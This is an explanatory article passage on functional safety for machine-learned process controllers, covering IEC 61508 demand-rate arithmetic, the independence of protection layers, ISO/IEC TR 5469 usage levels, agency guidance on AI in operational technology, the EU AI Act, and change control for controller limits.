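Two international standards cover the calculation. IEC 61508 applies to electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act, and the basic formula is

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If a shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 200 and there is one demand every ten years, the plant can expect 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years. If a learned controller runs closer to the limits and causes one demand a year, the plant can expect one accident in 200 years with the same shutdown system, which is ten times the earlier rate.

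A short trial would probably not reveal the difference. If demands average one a year, the chance of seeing none in three months is e^(−0.25), or 78%. Engineers can learn more by counting milder events that usually come before a demand, such as high-pressure alarms.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. These are the bands for systems that seldom have to act:

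| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The shutdown system in the example is in the SIL 2 band. To get back to one accident in 2,000 years with one demand a year, it would have to fail on only 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3.

The probability that a shutdown valve fails when needed depends on how often staff test it. Suppose the valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, and the probability is 1 in 200. With a test every two years, it would be 1 in 100.

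The formula overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. With ten demands a year, it gives one accident every 20 years, but a valve that fails once in 100 years, and that staff repair after each failure, cannot cause accidents that often. IEC 61508 therefore uses dangerous failures per hour for systems in frequent use. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), the low-demand bands apply up to one demand a year, so the plant in the example is at the limit.

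A learned controller can also create demands that the shutdown system was always too slow to meet. Suppose the trip takes 30 seconds to cut off the steam, and the equipment can withstand 2 bar above the trip setting. Under the old controls, the pressure never rose faster than 1 bar a minute, so it would exceed the setting by at most 0.5 bar. If a learned controller moves two valves together and the pressure rises by 6 bar a minute, it will exceed the setting by 3 bar. The trip would then act too late to protect the equipment every time, however often staff had tested the valve.

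### Which layers earn credit

Instead of upgrading the shutdown system to SIL 3, the plant could add another layer that stops nine out of ten dangerous excursions. If this layer and the shutdown system are independent, the accident rate returns to 1 × 0.1 × 0.005 per year, or one accident in 2,000 years.

A software filter might well stop nine out of ten, but it often uses the same sensors as everything else. Suppose a faulty pressure sensor accounts for 0.002 of the shutdown system's failure probability of 0.005, and the filter relies on that sensor too. The chance that both fail is then

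0.002 + 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0023

The plant would have an accident about once every 435 years on average, not once every 2,000. Even with a perfect filter, the average time between accidents could be no longer than 500 years, because a failure of the shared sensor would still disable both.

The layers described so far differ widely in how much credit they could earn:

| Layer | What it usually shares with the learned controller | Credit |
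|---|---|---|
| Filter in the controller's own software | Processor, sensors, often the plant model | None |
| Rule check in the plant's control system | Sensors and valves | At most a factor of 10, and only with its own sensor and its own way to stop the process |
| Operator responding to an alarm | The sensor behind the alarm | About a factor of 10, if the alarm has its own sensor and leaves enough time |
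| Interlock, such as a chiller's flow switch | Little apart from the power supply | Yes, if staff test it and nobody has bypassed it |
| Separate shutdown system | Nothing, if the designers kept it separate | According to its integrity level |

The factor of 10 for a rule check comes from IEC 61511, which allows no more credit than that for any layer in the ordinary control system. The factor for operators matches the error rate of one in ten that HSE gives as typical.

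A mathematical proof does not change the first row, because it does not cover a crashed processor or a drifting sensor, the failures that independence is meant to handle.

### Machine learning in the safety standards

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), it does not recommend AI in safety functions at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. A neural network could therefore hardly replace the shutdown system's logic in the example.

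In January 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, TR 5469, under the title *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024). It contains advice rather than requirements. The full text is also available as an Indian standard, BIS's *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024). The report sorts AI by its effect on safety functions:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
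|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety system but does not run in it |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Has no effect on any safety function, because it is sufficiently separate |

It also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep neural networks usually belong to class II or III.

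The learned controller in the worked example matches the report's example of level C, which is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. It affects the demand rate even though no cable connects it to the shutdown system, a separation that might seem to place it in level D.

At level D, existing methods are enough for any class of AI, and the AI may keep learning while it runs. At level C, the AI must finish learning before it runs, class II technology must meet additional requirements, and there is no accepted way to use class III. A controller that retrains every day, like the one in the two Trane buildings, would not qualify for level C. In most buildings the question may not arise, because functional safety is mainly about harm to people and the environment.

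Even specialists can find it difficult to distinguish level C from level D. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed software that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. They assign it to level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the forecasts. But the software is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, which would lower the demand rate, as in the example for level C. A forecast that wrongly reassured operators could raise the demand rate.

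The architectures recommended in TR 5469 include a conventional fallback controller and a supervisor that keeps the AI within a safe set of actions. According to the BIS text, simple output limits can leave the AI doing little more than following the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using AI. For plants that respond slowly, the text suggests barrier functions, which can also trigger the switch to a conventional controller. If the supervisor itself uses AI, as the learned filters of Zhang and colleagues and others do, its designers have to consider how independent it is of the AI it supervises.

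Human supervision can also add risk. In one of the report's examples, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The British standards body, BSI, says the work is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. The specification will be more binding than the report, but it is still a draft. The comment period for its third part, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC), and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as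 under development.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the first two parts closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II in combination with TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although the integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The second part adds requirements on common-cause failures (IEC, 2026).

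Process plants will have to wait longer for a new edition of their safety standard, IEC 61511. The collection that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition, with an amendment from 2017.

### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

On 3 December 2025, the NSA and eight other agencies from seven countries released *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (NSA, 2025). Operational technology is the computers and networks that control physical equipment. CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia led the work on this voluntary guidance. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include its failures in existing safety procedures.

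The agencies recommend limiting direct control by AI without a human in the loop, but they do not say that a person must approve every command. For AI that updates control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in when triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from an alternative sensor. The alternative sensor matters most, because a person who looks only at the controller's own readings is misled by the same errors.

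They are stricter about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The controllers in Google's data centres and at ENEOS Materials are not language models, but plant operators might use one to write or revise a constraint list. Someone who knows the equipment would then have to check every limit before it took effect.

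### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, includes in its high-risk category AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep automatic logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under the 2024 text, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category to December 2027 at the latest, so companies need to check which date applies.

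Whether the Act covers a learned controller depends on what counts as a safety component. The definition includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. The second criterion could cover a learned controller in a district heating plant. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitoring or fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A controller that only saves energy does not fit that description well.

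The safety layer fits the EU AI Act's definition of a safety component better than the controller does. Fixed rules written entirely by people fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so a list of valve limits would not count. A neural network that filters commands in a water supply system could be both AI and a safety component, so the high-risk rules could apply to the filter but not to the controller it checks. Chemical plants and ordinary commercial buildings are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though other parts of the Act can apply to AI built into regulated machinery.

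### Who may change a limit

A small change to a limit can have a large effect on the demand rate. Suppose a learned controller holds a column at its pressure limit of 9 bar, and the shutdown system trips at 10 bar. Each day's highest pressure is normally distributed around the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar. The pressure reaches 10 bar about once in six years. If someone raises the limit to 9.5 bar to save steam, the pressure reaches 10 bar about 17 times a year.

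In a hazardous plant, a change to the controller's limits should go through the same change control as a new trip setting. A manager might treat it as an ordinary adjustment because the safety system itself hasn't changed. The person requesting the change gives a reason and estimates its effect on demands on the safety system, and someone else who knows the equipment approves it. Staff then try the new limit in shadow mode or raise it in small steps, and a temporary limit expires automatically.

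Access rights should reflect what each limit protects. The learned controller should not be able to write to any of the three lists of limits. The energy team can adjust the controller's envelope within the limits of the local control system, and only process safety staff should be able to change a trip. If a single account can edit all three lists, one mistake or stolen password can disable them together.

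CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise, nobody may be able to tell after an incident whether the controller or an operator opened a valve. The log should also record the limits in force at the time of each action. Neither Google nor Trane published these limits.

Remote connections are harder to reconcile with the guidance, because the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and grants no permanent access from outside. Software that only gives advice can work this way, but a controller in the cloud has to send commands back. One solution is to run the controller on site, an option the agencies suggest raising with suppliers. Another is for the local control system to fetch proposed setpoints from a buffer and check them against limits that nobody can edit remotely.

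An attack also makes the probabilities in the accident calculation unreliable. The calculation uses a failure rate of 1 in 200, which treats shutdown system failures as chance events unrelated to what the controller is doing. An attacker can disable the shutdown system first and then drive the plant past its limits. According to BSI, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires designers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. It refers them to other standards for detailed cybersecurity requirements.

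### The cost of independence

One objection to strict independence is that it costs too much. A separate sensor, valve and logic unit must be installed and regularly tested, and each additional trip can stop production by mistake. Flehmig and colleagues describe emergency shutdowns as costly and disruptive. Independent limits can also reduce the savings, because they usually have to be simple, and a simple limit that is safe in the worst conditions is too strict in all others.

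Whether a learned controller is worth using depends on how bad an accident would be. Suppose the controller saves $60,000 a year, and an accident would cost $20 million. If it also raises the accident rate from one in 2,000 years to one in 200, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a year, so the controller loses money. An independent layer that costs $25,000 a year and restores the old rate leaves a net gain of $35,000. If an accident could kill people, the plant has to keep the risk tolerable whatever the savings.

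If the worst outcome is a building that gets too warm and $20,000 in complaints and repairs, the same change in accident rate adds only $90 a year, so a separate shutdown system would not be worth the money.

Also, only the layers counted in the accident-rate calculation need to be independent. A hazardous plant usually has these already, and they reduce the savings only if the controller would profit from operating beyond the trip settings. The projection or predictive filter above them can share the controller's sensors and use a detailed model to work closer to the limits. If a trip costs $40,000 in lost production and would otherwise happen once a year, a filter that prevents nine out of ten trips saves an average of $36,000 a year, even though it isn't counted in the accident-rate calculation.
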